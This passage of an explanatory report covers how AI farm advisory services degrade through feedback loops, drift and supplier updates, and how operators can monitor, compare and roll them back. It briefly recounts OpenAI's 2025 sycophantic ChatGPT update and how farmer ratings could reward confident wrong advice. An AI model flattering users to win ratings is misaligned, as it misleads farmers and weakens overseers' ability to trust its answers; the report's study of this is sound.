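A second reward signal from agronomists could prevent the decline. If 90% of agronomists preferred checking first, their reward model would score that answer 2.2 points higher than spraying, and farmers' ratings would need more than 72% of the combined weight before training favoured spraying. If the agronomists' reward model had been trained on few questions like this one and estimated their preference at 60%, farmers' ratings would need more than 32%. The danger would therefore be greatest on questions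 that experts rarely review. This resembles OpenAI's explanation of its own failure, in which new signals weakened the one that had kept sycophancy in check.

The result depends on farmers preferring "spray now", and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Farmers who tested the new FarmerChat found it natural for the assistant to ask a question or two before answering, and many farmers would be glad to save the price of a spray. If only 40% preferred "spray now", the strongest training in the table would cut it to about 5% of answers and raise accuracy to 68%. Before training, an operator could check what farmers prefer by showing a few hundred of them both answers, and have agronomists judge the same pairs.

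## Which changes come from the advice and which would have come anyway

An advisory system can get worse even if nobody trains it on farmers' ratings. Farmers who act on the advice may change the prices or pests that the advice was about. New weather, pests and regulations would make old advice wrong even if no farmer had ever used the system. The right remedy depends on which cause is larger. Retraining on recent data usually helps when outside changes are the main cause, but it can make the problem worse when the advice itself caused the change.

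### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast an economy reliably, because people would act on any forecast they trusted and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the modern study of this problem back to him. Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction, meaning prediction that influences what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road becomes congested.

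Crop prices could work in a similar way. Suppose a service tells onion growers what price to expect at harvest. A high forecast persuades them to plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price. In this invented market, growers harvest *q* thousand crates, and the price in rupees per crate is 200 − *q*. They plant enough to harvest

*q* = 20 + *d* × forecast,

where *d* measures how strongly they respond. The price is therefore 180 − *d* × forecast. The developers use the simplest possible model and take each season's price as the next season's forecast.

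| Season | Forecast (*d* = 0.8) | Price | Error | Forecast (*d* = 1.2) | Price | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 84 | 36 | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| 2 | 84 | 112.8 | 28.8 | 72 | 93.6 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 112.8 | 89.8 | 23.0 | 93.6 | 67.7 | 25.9 |
| 4 | 89.8 | 108.2 | 18.4 | 67.7 | 98.8 | 31.1 |

With *d* = 0.8, the forecasts get closer to 100 with retraining, the only forecast that comes true after growers have acted on it. With *d* = 1.2, such a forecast also exists, at about 81.8, but retraining moves the forecasts further from it each season. Developers who never retrained would have kept forecasting 90 and been wrong by 18 rupees every season, while those who retrained are wrong by 31 rupees by the fourth season.

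The swings could not widen forever, since growers have limited land and would stop trusting forecasts this bad. They might also have happened without the service. In economists' "cobweb" model of farm markets, growers decide what to plant based on last season's price. If the onion growers already did that, prices would follow the same path without the service.

The two markets illustrate a general result that Perdomo and colleagues proved. They write θ for a model's parameters (here, just the forecast) and D(θ) for the data that appear after developers release that model. Three quantities determine whether retraining settles down:

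- **ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model:** if the parameters change by one unit, the data shift by at most ε on average.
- **γ, the curvature of the error:** the larger it is, the more steeply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values.
- **β, the sensitivity of the error's slope to the data:** if a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the error with respect to the parameters changes by at most β.

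If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges on a single stable model. After *k* rounds, the distance from that model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the starting distance. In the onion market, if the developers measure error as half the squared difference between forecast and price, γ and β both equal 1 and ε equals *d*, so convergence is guaranteed when *d* is below 1. With *d* = 0.8, the forecast's distance from the stable value of 100 rupees shrinks by a fifth each season, so a forecast that starts 20 rupees away takes 14 seasons to come within one rupee.

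Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on observed outcomes can undermine the guarantee. This is a problem for any system that receives harvest data mainly for the varieties it recommends. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports stability results for language models that are similar to the earlier ones.

### Stable forecasts and the best forecast

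A stable model is one that developers would keep after retraining on the data it produced. An optimal model has the lowest error of all possible models once people have responded to it. If Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on data D, the two definitions are

θ(stable) = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ(stable))),

θ(optimal) = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)).

In the onion market the two are the same, because a forecast of 100 is exactly right. They can differ when a model is too simple to be right everywhere. Suppose the service has to send the same forecast to two districts. In the first, growers respond to the forecast, so the price ends up at 200 minus the forecast. In the second, the price is 130 whatever the forecast.

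| | Forecast | Price in first district | Price in second district | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 110 | 90 | 130 | 400 |
| Optimal | 106 | 94 | 130 | 360 |

With a forecast of 106, the two prices average 112, so developers who retrained would raise the forecast and eventually settle on 110, which is worse. They could easily confirm that 110 was stable by retraining and seeing no change, but to confirm that 106 was optimal, they would have to know what prices every other forecast would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never give developers a reason to change them. The system that keeps recommending variety A is stable in this way.

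Even the optimal forecast may not be best for growers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can become more accurate by learning about people or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Lowering the forecast from 110 to 106 improves accuracy partly because growers in the first district plant less, whether or not that is good for them.

### Whether advice has moved real prices

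A forecast can move a price only if it reaches enough growers. Suppose 10% of the growers in the market with *d* = 1.2 used the service and the rest ignored it. The effective *d* would be 0.12, and each round of retraining would remove 88% of the remaining error. Price swings would keep widening only if more than 83% of growers followed the forecasts, including neighbours who heard them second-hand and users of other services that sent the same ones.

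There is good evidence that farmers change how much they plant after a forecast. In *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly assigned 250 Indian villages to receive an early forecast of the monsoon's arrival, an insurance product or neither. Some farmers learned that the growing season would probably be shorter than they had expected. They planted almost 25% less land and bought about a third less fertiliser than farmers who had similar expectations but got no forecast, according to Down To Earth's *How accurate long-range forecasts of monsoon onset can be climate adaptation tool*.

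Farmers can't change the monsoon by acting on a rain forecast, so rain forecasts don't have the onion forecast's problem. But if enough farmers in one market planted less in response, a price forecast that assumed a normal harvest would be too low. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* describes surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar which found that the Indian government's 2025 monsoon messages led some farmers to change their crops and inputs as well as their sowing dates. Crop changes are probably the most likely to affect prices, because they can move many farmers into the same market at once.

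The best field evidence on market prices comes from *Search Costs, Intermediation, and Trade* (Bergquist, McIntosh and Startz, 2024), a study of Kudu, a text-message service that matches buyers and sellers of crops in Uganda. The researchers randomly assigned Kudu among 110 subcounties with almost three million people and followed prices in 236 markets for three years. Prices rose where crops were plentiful and fell where they were scarce, so price gaps between markets with Kudu shrank, but the average price did not change.

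Kudu shows that a digital service can change farm prices, but it did so by connecting traders, not by advising farmers. Few farmers used the platform. Bergquist and colleagues found no effect in a separate experimental group that received price information without the matching service. They also describe an earlier finding that radio broadcasts seemed to raise the prices Ugandan farmers received. The researchers who found this later accounted for effects across the whole market and saw little change in average farm revenue.

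Price information has sometimes helped the farmers who get it. *Price Information, Inter-Village Networks, and ‘Bargaining Spillovers’* (Nyarko, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in Ghana in which this information raised the prices farmers received for yams by 9% in the first year but had no effect on other crops. Buyers and sellers usually bargain over yams, so a farmer who knows the going rate can hold out for more, even if the amount of yam reaching the market stays the same.

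We found no trial that measured whether an AI advisory service changed a crop price. The onion market example is still a prediction from theory, and its assumptions are most plausible when the crop is perishable, the market is small and local, and nearly every grower uses the service.

### Pests that adapt to shared advice

Advice can also change what works against a pest. When farmers spray, susceptible insects die and resistant ones survive to breed. A service that recommended the same product to everyone could make resistance spread faster.

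A rough calculation shows how much the share of sprayed fields might affect the speed at which resistance spreads. Suppose one insect in 10,000 is resistant, a spray kills 90% of susceptible insects, and insects from all the fields mix before they breed. If farmers spray 30% of fields with the product, 73% of susceptible insects survive each generation, and it takes about 29 generations for half the insects to be resistant. If the service persuades farmers to spray 80% of fields, only 28% of susceptible insects survive each generation, and it takes about seven generations.

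The calculation leaves out how insects inherit resistance and assumes that resistance has no drawbacks for them, so the real numbers could differ a lot. It also does not show that any advisory service has had this effect. Many farmers would spray without being told to, and the same service could slow resistance by advising them to check their plants before spraying or to alternate between products.

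Resistance would also break an assumption in the basic version of performative prediction theory, which is that the data depend only on the current model and not on earlier ones. Onion growers might roughly fit this assumption if they looked only at the latest forecast. But an insect population that had become resistant would stay resistant for some time after the service stopped recommending the product, so developers would have to find a treatment for a different pest population from the one they started with.

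### When acting on a prediction hides whether it was right

In medicine, acting on a prediction can make it impossible to tell whether the prediction was right. If doctors predict that a patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest will not recover, they may withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and the records appear to confirm the prediction.

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,391 cardiac arrest patients at one American centre. For 1,431 of them, nobody could tell from the records what would have happened if treatment had continued. They had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest when doctors might have limited their care. Thirty-eight experts reviewed these cases. In 913 (64%), at least one expert thought the patient would have had at least a 1%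 chance of waking and leaving hospital alive with continued treatment.

That is a low threshold, and Elmer and colleagues found much less disagreement with the doctors at higher ones. At least one expert estimated a chance of 10% or more in only 14% of cases. The experts also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. The study shows why researchers should not count every such death as a correct prediction, though it does not show that most of these patients would have recovered.

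One way to get better evidence is to study patients whose doctors did not withdraw life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* followed 101 of them in eight German hospitals. Two-thirds had a poor outcome after a year. Single warning signs were sometimes wrong, but no patient with two or more within 14 days did well. Since only about 33 patients did well, the combined signs could still be wrong a few per cent of the time. These patients may also have differed from those whose doctors withdrew life support early.

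A successful response to a good prediction can make the prediction look wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors treat the patients early, their blood pressure stays up, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

A pest warning could fail in the same way. Suppose a service correctly warns 100 farmers that each has a 60% chance of serious damage without treatment. Eighty of them spray, which prevents 90% of the serious damage in their fields. About five sprayed fields and 12 unsprayed ones suffer serious damage, or 17 in all. If developers retrained the model on these results without recording who had sprayed, the model would estimate the risk at 17%. Its next warnings would be milder, fewer farmers would spray, and more of them would lose crops.

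The opposite mistake is also possible. If a service predicts that sorghum will do badly on a farm, the farmer may plant it on her worst soil without fertiliser. The poor harvest would then make the prediction look right. In both cases the developers need to know what the farmer did, because they can't judge the prediction from the harvest alone.

### What changes without the system's help

Many changes in farming have nothing to do with advice. In 2025 the monsoon stopped moving north across India for 20 days, as PxD reports in *Pioneering AI powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*. PxD's forecasts predicted the pause. A system based on an ordinary planting calendar would have told farmers farther north, where the rain had not yet arrived, to sow on the usual date.

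Farmers often have to make planting decisions before they can see what the rain does. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* explains that many hear when the monsoon has reached the southern tip of India but don't act until it reaches them. By then it may be too late to switch crops or plant more land. Advice that would have been right in a normal year can therefore leave a farmer with few options.

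Whether the pause counts as concept drift depends on the system's inputs. If they are only the crop, the place and the date, the right answer to "should I sow now?" has changed, so P(*y*|*x*) has changed. If they also include a good forecast, the rule "sow when steady rain is close" may still be correct, and only the weather in *x* has changed. Adding the forecast lets the system adapt to a late monsoon without retraining.

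Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, argues for classifying drift by its cause. In simulations, changes with different causes left different patterns in the data and in the model's performance. For a farm service, a late monsoon should affect many crops in one region at once, while a withdrawn pesticide should affect one group of answers everywhere the ban applies. These patterns could suggest where to look for the cause, but some causes can produce similar patterns. If a treatment stops working in one district, the cause could be resistance or a bad batch of pesticide.

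New pests can make an old knowledge base misleading. Fall armyworm reached Africa in 2016 and India in 2018, and documents written before then would have led a system to blame caterpillar damage in maize on other insects. It is harder to notice when new seed varieties have made advice outdated, because they don't make old statements false. An answer may still describe variety A correctly but no longer be the best advice once shops sell a better variety.

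A frozen system, which nobody changes after release, therefore still becomes less accurate. Singh and colleagues estimate that pesticide approvals and resistance shift within one to three years, which gives some idea of the pace. If a system began with 95% of its pesticide answers right and a tenth of the right answers went out of date each year, only 69% would be right after three years, even though the software would still give the same answers as on its first day.

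Collis and colleagues report that the work of finding, checking and maintaining content continued throughout the AIEP projects. Most teams used from dozens to more than 100 sources. If a team had 100 documents and publishers revised each one every four years on average, staff would have to check a new version about every two weeks. A replaceable index like KrishokTech's helps corrections reach farmers faster, but somebody still has to notice that the guidance has changed.

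### When the supplier changes the model

Most farm services also depend on models that other companies control. A spoken question in the AIEP systems usually passed through at least four models, and a supplier could change any of them. If a new speech model handled crop names worse, farmers would get worse answers even though the language model and the knowledge base had not changed.

Such changes can happen fast. OpenAI released its sycophantic ChatGPT update over two days in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. A similar update to the model behind a farm service could change the advice thousands of farmers receive before the service's agronomists have reviewed any of the new answers. Operators can reduce this risk by using a dated version of a model where the supplier offers one, but only until the supplier retires that version. They have more control with an open-weight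 model, which they can download and run themselves, but this requires more engineering.

Newer models are often much better, so refusing all of them would also be a mistake. Collis and colleagues note that some recent models have improved substantially in certain languages with little training data. They also report that teams struggle to judge whether a new model would improve their service enough to justify the work of adopting it. When a supplier retires the old model, the team has to switch even if it hasn't been able to make that judgement.

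Outside changes and supplier updates probably degrade today's chat services more than feedback loops through prices or pests do. A pesticide ban makes an answer wrong the day it takes effect, however few farmers use the service, while advice has to reach a large share of the market before it moves prices. The comparison is less certain for less noticeable loops, such as experts neglecting sorghum because sorghum growers have stopped asking about it. It could also change as services grow, because operators can safely ignore a system's effect on prices when it reaches 2% of a district's onion growers but not when it reaches 80%.

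### Telling the causes apart

Developers can separate some of the causes by keeping a frozen copy of the system and running it on new questions. In an invented example, a service scored 90% in January and 75% in December. Its developers kept the January version, and agronomists wrote up-to-date reference answers to both months' questions.

| Version | Questions from | Reference answers from | Score |
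|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | January | 90% |
| January | January | December | 83% |
| January | December | December | 80% |
| December | December | December | 75% |

The January version loses seven points because the right answers have changed, and three more because farmers are asking different questions. The remaining five points of the drop come from changes made to the system since January. The developers could find out which change caused that loss by undoing them one at a time, starting with the language model. In this case, the team would do better to go back to the January version and update its documents than to keep adjusting the December one.

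The frozen copy has to include the prompt, the documents and every model, which may be impossible if a supplier has retired one of the models. It also can't show whether the advice caused the questions or the correct answers to change, because the December questions come from farmers who have used the live service for a year and whose fields contain whatever pests survived its recommendations.

To tell which changes come from the advice, developers need a comparison group of farmers who did not receive it. Suppose the share of resistant insects rose from 5% to 20% in districts with the service and from 5% to 15% in similar districts without it. Ten points of the rise would probably have happened anyway, and the other five may be due to the service. Comparing districts works better than comparing individual farms because neighbouring farms share insects and markets.

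Even large areas affect each other. In Uganda, Kudu drew trade away from markets without it, which exaggerated the difference between the two groups. Bergquist and colleagues used a model of trade between markets to correct for this and estimated that Kudu had raised total trade by 1%, about a third of what the simple comparison implied. Pests would probably bias the comparison the other way. Resistant insects would spread into districts without the service, making the two groups look more alike, so the comparison would understate the harm.

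The registered FarmerChat trial in Kenya would probably miss any effect on prices because its 600 villages are all in one county and many of them presumably sell in the same markets, so a lower price would hurt farmers in every group. *Scaling Agricultural Policy Interventions* warns that small trials may not capture the market-wide effects that emerge when a programme grows, and uses a model of Ugandan farming to estimate them for a subsidy on modern inputs. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) suggests that researchers may not need to assign whole areas to one group if a market has many buyers and sellers. They would then need convincing estimates of how supply and demand respond to price, which may be hard to get for a minor crop.

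Developers can also test for a loop by deliberately changing the system's output. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out that ordinary drift detectors can show that the data has changed, but not whether the model caused the change. Their CheckerBoard method temporarily replaces the model's predictions, assigning one prediction to some kinds of cases and a different one to the rest, then swapping the two after a set number of cases. If a kind of case repeatedly becomes more common after receiving a particular prediction, the predictions are probably affecting the data.

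In simulations, the method reliably detected strong feedback loops but often missed weak ones unless each period was long. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without a loop. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested it only on data that were at least partly artificial. Their standard set-up used 100 periods, which would take 50 years for a crop with two seasons a year. No operator should give farmers arbitrary price forecasts or pesticide advice just to run a test.

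FarmerChat's suggested questions would suit the method much better. An operator could suggest questions about pests in half the districts and about soil in the other half, swap the topics every day, and complete 100 periods in just over three months. The operator would count only the questions farmers typed or spoke themselves. If those questions shifted towards whatever the app had just been suggesting, some of what looked like farmers' own demand would have come from the app.

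## Whether monitoring can detect decline in time

Finding the cause of a decline helps only if someone notices the decline early enough to act, and in farming that time can be short. A farmer who has already sown on the wrong date or sprayed the wrong product can't undo it, so a correction a month later can help only other farmers or her own next season.

Operators in other fields find this hard too. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in April and May 2025. The researchers sorted comments from more than 200 participants from companies, universities, civil society and federal agencies, along with statements from 87 papers, into six kinds of monitoring. These range from checking whether a system still works as intended to tracking its wider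 effects on people. The researchers found broad agreement that operators should monitor AI systems after release, but few tested methods or shared definitions. The study collects practitioners' views and doesn't test any method, so it can't show how often operators miss a decline.

An operator of a farm advisory system has seven main methods to choose from.

| Method | Earliest useful result | Can reveal | Can miss |
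|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics on incoming questions | Same day | New crops, topics or languages | Any change in the quality of answers |
| Repeated reference questions | Hours | Changed answers to the same questions | Errors outside the set |
| Expert review of sampled logs | Days to weeks | Wrong answers to real questions | Rare errors, and anything experts don't know |
| Ratings, repeated questions and departures | Days | Confusing or impractical answers | Wrong advice that farmers like |
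| A group kept on the old version | Days to a season | Harm from the new version | Faults that both versions share |
| Outcome surveys | Weeks to a season or more | Effects on pests, harvests and income | Harm to a small share of farmers |
| Incident reports | Unpredictable | Severe harm that no one foresaw | Harm that farmers don't recognise or report |

### Changes in what farmers ask

The cheapest method is to track the mix of incoming questions. Analysts often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of questions in each category during an earlier period, *eᵢ*, with the current share, *aᵢ*:

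PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*).

A category adds nothing if its share stays the same, and adds a positive amount if the share moves in either direction. Suppose maize, beans and tomatoes made up 50%, 30% and 20% of questions last month, and 35%, 30% and 35% this month. Then

PSI = (−0.15) × ln(0.35/0.50) + 0 + 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) ≈ 0.14.

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. An operator who followed this rule would investigate a value of 0.14. But the cause could simply be that farmers had finished planting maize and started asking about tomatoes, and every answer could be as good as before.

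Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes many of these alarms. If the shares last year were 36%, 30% and 34%, the index would be close to zero. But a new service has no earlier year to compare with, and rains that come three weeks late will still set off an alarm.

The index can also stay at zero while the advice gets worse. If a regulator withdraws a pesticide and farmers keep asking the same questions, the mix of questions doesn't change but some of the answers are now wrong. The index is more useful to an operator who already knows how accurate the system is on each topic. In the earlier example, the system answered 90% of soil questions and 60% of pest questions correctly. If pest questions rose from a fifth to half of the total, the index would be 0.42, and the operator could work out at once that accuracy had probably fallen from 84% to 75%.

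Chance also raises the index. Even if nothing has changed, its expected value is roughly (*k* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *k* is the number of categories and *n* and *m* are the numbers of questions in the two periods. With 20 crops and 200 questions in each period, that comes to 0.19, so a small service that tracked many crops would get false alarms constantly. The index also can't be calculated when a category has no questions in one of the periods. Analysts usually avoid this by merging rare categories, which could hide the first few questions about a new pest.

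### Asking the same questions again

Reference questions test the answers directly. In *Generative AI for Farming*, Loukides (2024) reports that Digital Green tested FarmerChat against "Golden QAs", questions with highly rated answers. He argues that operators need to do this constantly and at every stage, including translation and document selection. Written questions skip speech recognition, so a set for a voice service should include recordings. For example, a recording of a Hindi speaker asking about mushrooms would show whether a new speech model had started transcribing the word as "mosquitoes".

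Repeating a fixed set of test questions is probably the best defence against a supplier that changes a model without much notice. Software can run the whole set every night and flag any answer that differs from the previous one in a dose, a date or a product. It should ask each question several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the model gives a dangerous dose one time in ten, asking once has a 10% chance of exposing it and asking ten times has a 65% chance.

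The set of reference questions has to be fairly large. Suppose that after an update, 7% of answers go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, a net fall of five percentage points. An operator would need about 280 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this. With the 114 questions that agronomists wrote for the AIEP projects, the chance would be a little over 40%.

Reference answers also go out of date. If staff remove a withdrawn pesticide from the knowledge base but forget to update the reference answers, the corrected system will score worse than the old one. If developers correct the system's answer to every reference question it gets wrong, the score will recover even if the system still gets similar questions wrong. A participant in the NIST workshops raised a version of this problem, asking how a tighter loop between monitoring and fixes affects the monitoring of drift.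 Agronomists can reduce the problem by hiding some reference questions from the developers and replacing some each season.

### How many answers experts have to read

Reviewing real conversations avoids most of these weaknesses because the questions come from farmers. But nobody knows the right answers until an expert supplies them. Rao and colleagues list this among the main barriers to checking whether a deployed system still works, because correct answers for live data often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available.

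The number of answers an expert has to read depends on how small a decline the operator wants to detect. To compare two separate samples with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, each sample needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 90% to 85%,

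*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680 answers per round.

A fall to 80% would need only about 200, but a fall to 88% would need about 3,800.

At three minutes per answer, 680 answers take 34 hours, which a team of four could manage every month. Getting the same assurance for each of the 19 combinations of crop and topic in Digital Green's test set would take almost 13,000 answers and about 650 hours. Most operators will therefore be able to detect a general decline within weeks, but not a similar decline in advice on a single combination, such as harvesting vegetables.

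Even monthly checks can be too slow to prevent much of the harm. If accuracy fell from 90% to 85% at a service that answers 8,000 questions a day, farmers would receive about 12,000 extra wrong answers in 30 days.

An operator who compares each month only with the previous one will probably never notice a decline of one point a month, so the operator should also compare each round with a fixed baseline. Participants in the NIST workshops described both baselines and thresholds for action as gaps in current practice. Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level have up to a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year.

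Digital Green's published routines show how hard it is for manual review to keep up with growth. According to Loukides, the organisation manually reviewed 15% of FarmerChat's usage logs in June 2024. FarmerChat had answered about 300,000 questions by then, so reviewing 15% of them would have meant 45,000 reviews, or about 2,250 hours at three minutes each. If a million users each asked one question a month, reviewing 15% at the same pace would take nearly 50 full-time reviewers.

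The target for expert review should be a number of answers rather than a fixed percentage. The precision of an estimate depends on how many answers experts read and hardly at all on their share of the total, so a random sample of 680 answers gives about as precise an estimate for a service with a million questions as for one with 20,000. Loukides doesn't say whether Digital Green chose its 15% at random.

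The newer routine, from March 2026, is more selective. Singh and colleagues report that experts had reviewed over 25,000 questions and answers from four countries, which is less than 2% of the more than 1.5 million questions FarmerChat had handled, if there were no other reviews. Prioritizing some questions, such as those on which the model had low confidence, is a sensible way to choose training data, but the results can't measure overall accuracy. If more low-confidence answers entered the queue one month, the error rate among reviewed answers would rise even if the system hadn't changed. Adding a random sample to the queue would solve this, and the previously scored answers that Digital Green already includes would help reviewers tell whether scores fell because the system got worse or because a reviewer was stricter.

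### Farmers' signals and a group on the old version

Signals from farmers arrive sooner than expert reviews, and software can count all of them. They are most useful when the operator keeps a small group of farmers on the old version, because weather, prices and the time of year then affect both groups.

Suppose a service gives 8,000 answers a day and keeps 5% of its farmers on the old version, who receive 400 of those answers. Farmers on the old version repeat their question within a day after 10% of answers. If the new version raises this to 12%, the operator has an 80% chance of detecting the difference once the old version has given about 1,900 answers, which takes roughly five days. Detection would take somewhat longer in practice because many of the answers go to the same few farmers.

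The operator would then know that something had changed, but not what. Farmers may be repeating themselves because the new version misunderstands their speech, or because its answers are longer and they want a summary. An expert could probably find out by reading a hundred of these conversations from each group.

A confident wrong answer is much harder to detect from farmers' feedback, because it may lead to fewer repeated questions and better ratings. OpenAI's A/B tests looked good in April 2025, even though some of its expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off. Ratings are also skewed by who responds. One participant in the NIST workshops expected that people would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them.

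If the new version is better, farmers kept on the old one get worse advice, so operators should limit how long they stay on it. Farmers also share advice with their neighbours, so assigning whole villages to each version would be better, as the Kenyan FarmerChat trial does with its groups. If both versions recommend a pesticide that no longer works, both groups will do badly and the comparison will show no difference.

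### Why harvest data arrive too late

Harvests would reveal some errors that neither farmers nor experts notice, but only after crops have been lost. Suppose an update in March causes a service to recommend an unsuitable maize variety in Kenya's Rift Valley. Farmers plant it around April and harvest from about October. If the operator surveys them in November and analyses the results in December, it learns of the error nine months after the update. It can correct the advice for the following April, but every farmer who planted the variety has already lost part of a harvest. The developers may also have replaced the model by then, in which case the results would be about a model no longer in use.

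The samples also have to be large. If harvests average 2.0 tonnes per hectare with a standard deviation of 0.6, detecting an average loss of 5% takes about 565 farmers with the new advice and the same number without it. If the bad advice reaches only 5% of farmers but reduces their harvests by 30%, the average loss is just 1.5%, and detecting it takes about 6,300 farmers in each group. These figures apply if each farm's harvest is independent of the others. A drought that hits a whole district would increase the number of farmers needed.

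Operators can get some results much earlier by asking farmers what happens before harvest. A farmer knows within two or three weeks whether her seed has come up, and often within days whether a spray has killed her crop. With these early reports, operators could catch the worst mistakes in time to warn other farmers, and sometimes in time for the same farmer to replant. The reports wouldn't reveal a fertiliser dose that cuts everyone's yield by a tenth.

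### Reports of harm

Statistics are a poor way to detect rare disasters, such as the loss of the Chinese farmer's sesame seedlings. An operator could learn more from one call by a farmer in that position than from a month of average scores, if the farmer can easily call and someone reads the report.

Operators first have to decide what to count. AI Act Explorer, a website on the European Union's AI law, quotes a definition of serious incidents that includes death and serious damage to health, property or the environment. A farm service could adopt something similar. Rao and colleagues found no settled practice, since incident databases use different criteria and no central body receives reports. Workshop participants also said that the incidents people record depend heavily on news coverage, which smallholders' crop failures rarely get.

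The absence of reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If each harmed farmer has a 5% chance of reporting it, an error that harms 20 farmers has a 36% chance of producing no reports. Farmers also can't report a loss they don't recognise. A dose that lowers a million harvests by 5% could do far more damage in total than the sesame error, but each farmer might be unable to tell the loss from the effect of poor rain.

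A farmer's report is most useful as the start of a search. If one farmer says a recommended spray killed her seedlings, staff can search the logs for everyone else who received the same advice and warn those who haven't sprayed yet.

### Evaluation beyond the answers

A farmer can also fail to benefit from a correct answer. *Beyond the model* (Kpodo, Jagannath R and colleagues, IFPRI, May 2026) recommends evaluating agricultural advisory systems at three levels. The model level covers the language model's factual accuracy and reasoning. The system level covers whether farmers find the service relevant, useful and easy to use. The process level covers governance, how the operator limits risks, and what human experts do. The framework grew out of a November 2025 discussion among researchers and practitioners, and the paper cites PxD's method as a promising example.

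In one assessment, PxD found that many users of an app couldn't change the language or check the temperature because they tapped the text labels instead of the icons next to them. No set of reference questions would have revealed this. A redesign that caused such a problem might show up as a sudden drop in questions in one language, so input statistics are worth watching even though they don't measure quality.

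Kpodo and colleagues also want operators to break down results by gender and social group, which can make a hidden decline much easier to detect. Suppose women ask 15% of the questions, and accuracy on their questions falls from 90% to 70% while men's stays at 90%. Overall accuracy falls by only three points, and a general sample of 680 answers would miss the decline more than half the time. If experts reviewed a sample of answers to women's questions, about 60 per round would be enough to detect it.

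The framework doesn't set a schedule, a threshold or a response to a falling score. Operators have to decide these themselves, preferably before anything goes wrong.

### Warnings and rollback

Participants in the NIST workshops often didn't know what should happen after monitoring found a problem. They asked who was responsible for fixing it and who had the power to act. An early-warning plan settles this in advance by linking each signal to an action, a deadline and a named person. A plan for a farm service might include the following triggers.

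| Trigger | First action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A reference answer contradicts the approved pesticide dose | Stop pesticide answers from the new version and refer farmers to a call centre | One hour |
| A regulator withdraws a product | Block its name, correct the documents and message farmers who were advised to use it | One day |
| A farmer reports poisoning or serious crop loss | Search the logs for the same advice | One day |
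| Accuracy in a round of 680 answers is more than 3.2 points below the baseline of 90% | Return farmers to the previous version if an update is the likely cause | Two days |
| The PSI exceeds 0.25 compared with the same month last year | Have experts review 100 answers on the topics that grew | One week |

The threshold of 3.2 points is the smallest observed fall that is statistically significant at the 5% level. A threshold of five points would miss about half of all true five-point falls, because random variation would make them look smaller.

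To roll back, an operator needs a complete frozen copy of the earlier system, which also helps to separate the causes of a decline. Staff should practise restoring it and be able to restore each part separately. If an update in December brought both a worse language model and a corrected list of pesticides, restoring the whole November version would fix the first problem, but the system would recommend banned products again.

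Good records make narrower corrections possible. Digital Green stores the source of every fact in its synthetic training data so that staff can find the affected facts when a document changes. An operator also needs to know which farmers received which answer, because restoring the old version protects only those who ask later. Farmers who were already told a wrong dose may still use it unless someone contacts them.

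Releasing updates in stages gives monitoring more time to work. Suppose the service with 8,000 questions a day gives everyone an update that lowers accuracy by five points, and the team takes a week to notice. Farmers would receive about 2,800 extra wrong answers. If only 5% of farmers get the update at first, the number is about 140, and two days of use still produce enough answers for a full expert review. Staged release can't limit the harm from a pesticide ban or a resistant pest, because these affect the old and new versions alike. Reading the regulator's notices each week will reveal a ban faster than any statistical test. The first warning of resistance will probably come from extension officers or from farmers who say that the spray didn't work.

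Loukides and Singh et al. both describe a good deal of checking at Digital Green, but neither gives a threshold for withdrawing a version. Digital Green may well have one that it hasn't published.

### The EU rule on feedback loops

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the EU AI Act's rule on feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove the risk that a system's biased outputs will affect its later inputs, or make that risk as small as they can, and must deal with any loops that remain. The article also suggests backup or fail-safe plans to make high-risk systems more robust. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 analysis of the article, lists feedback loops among the causes of drift.

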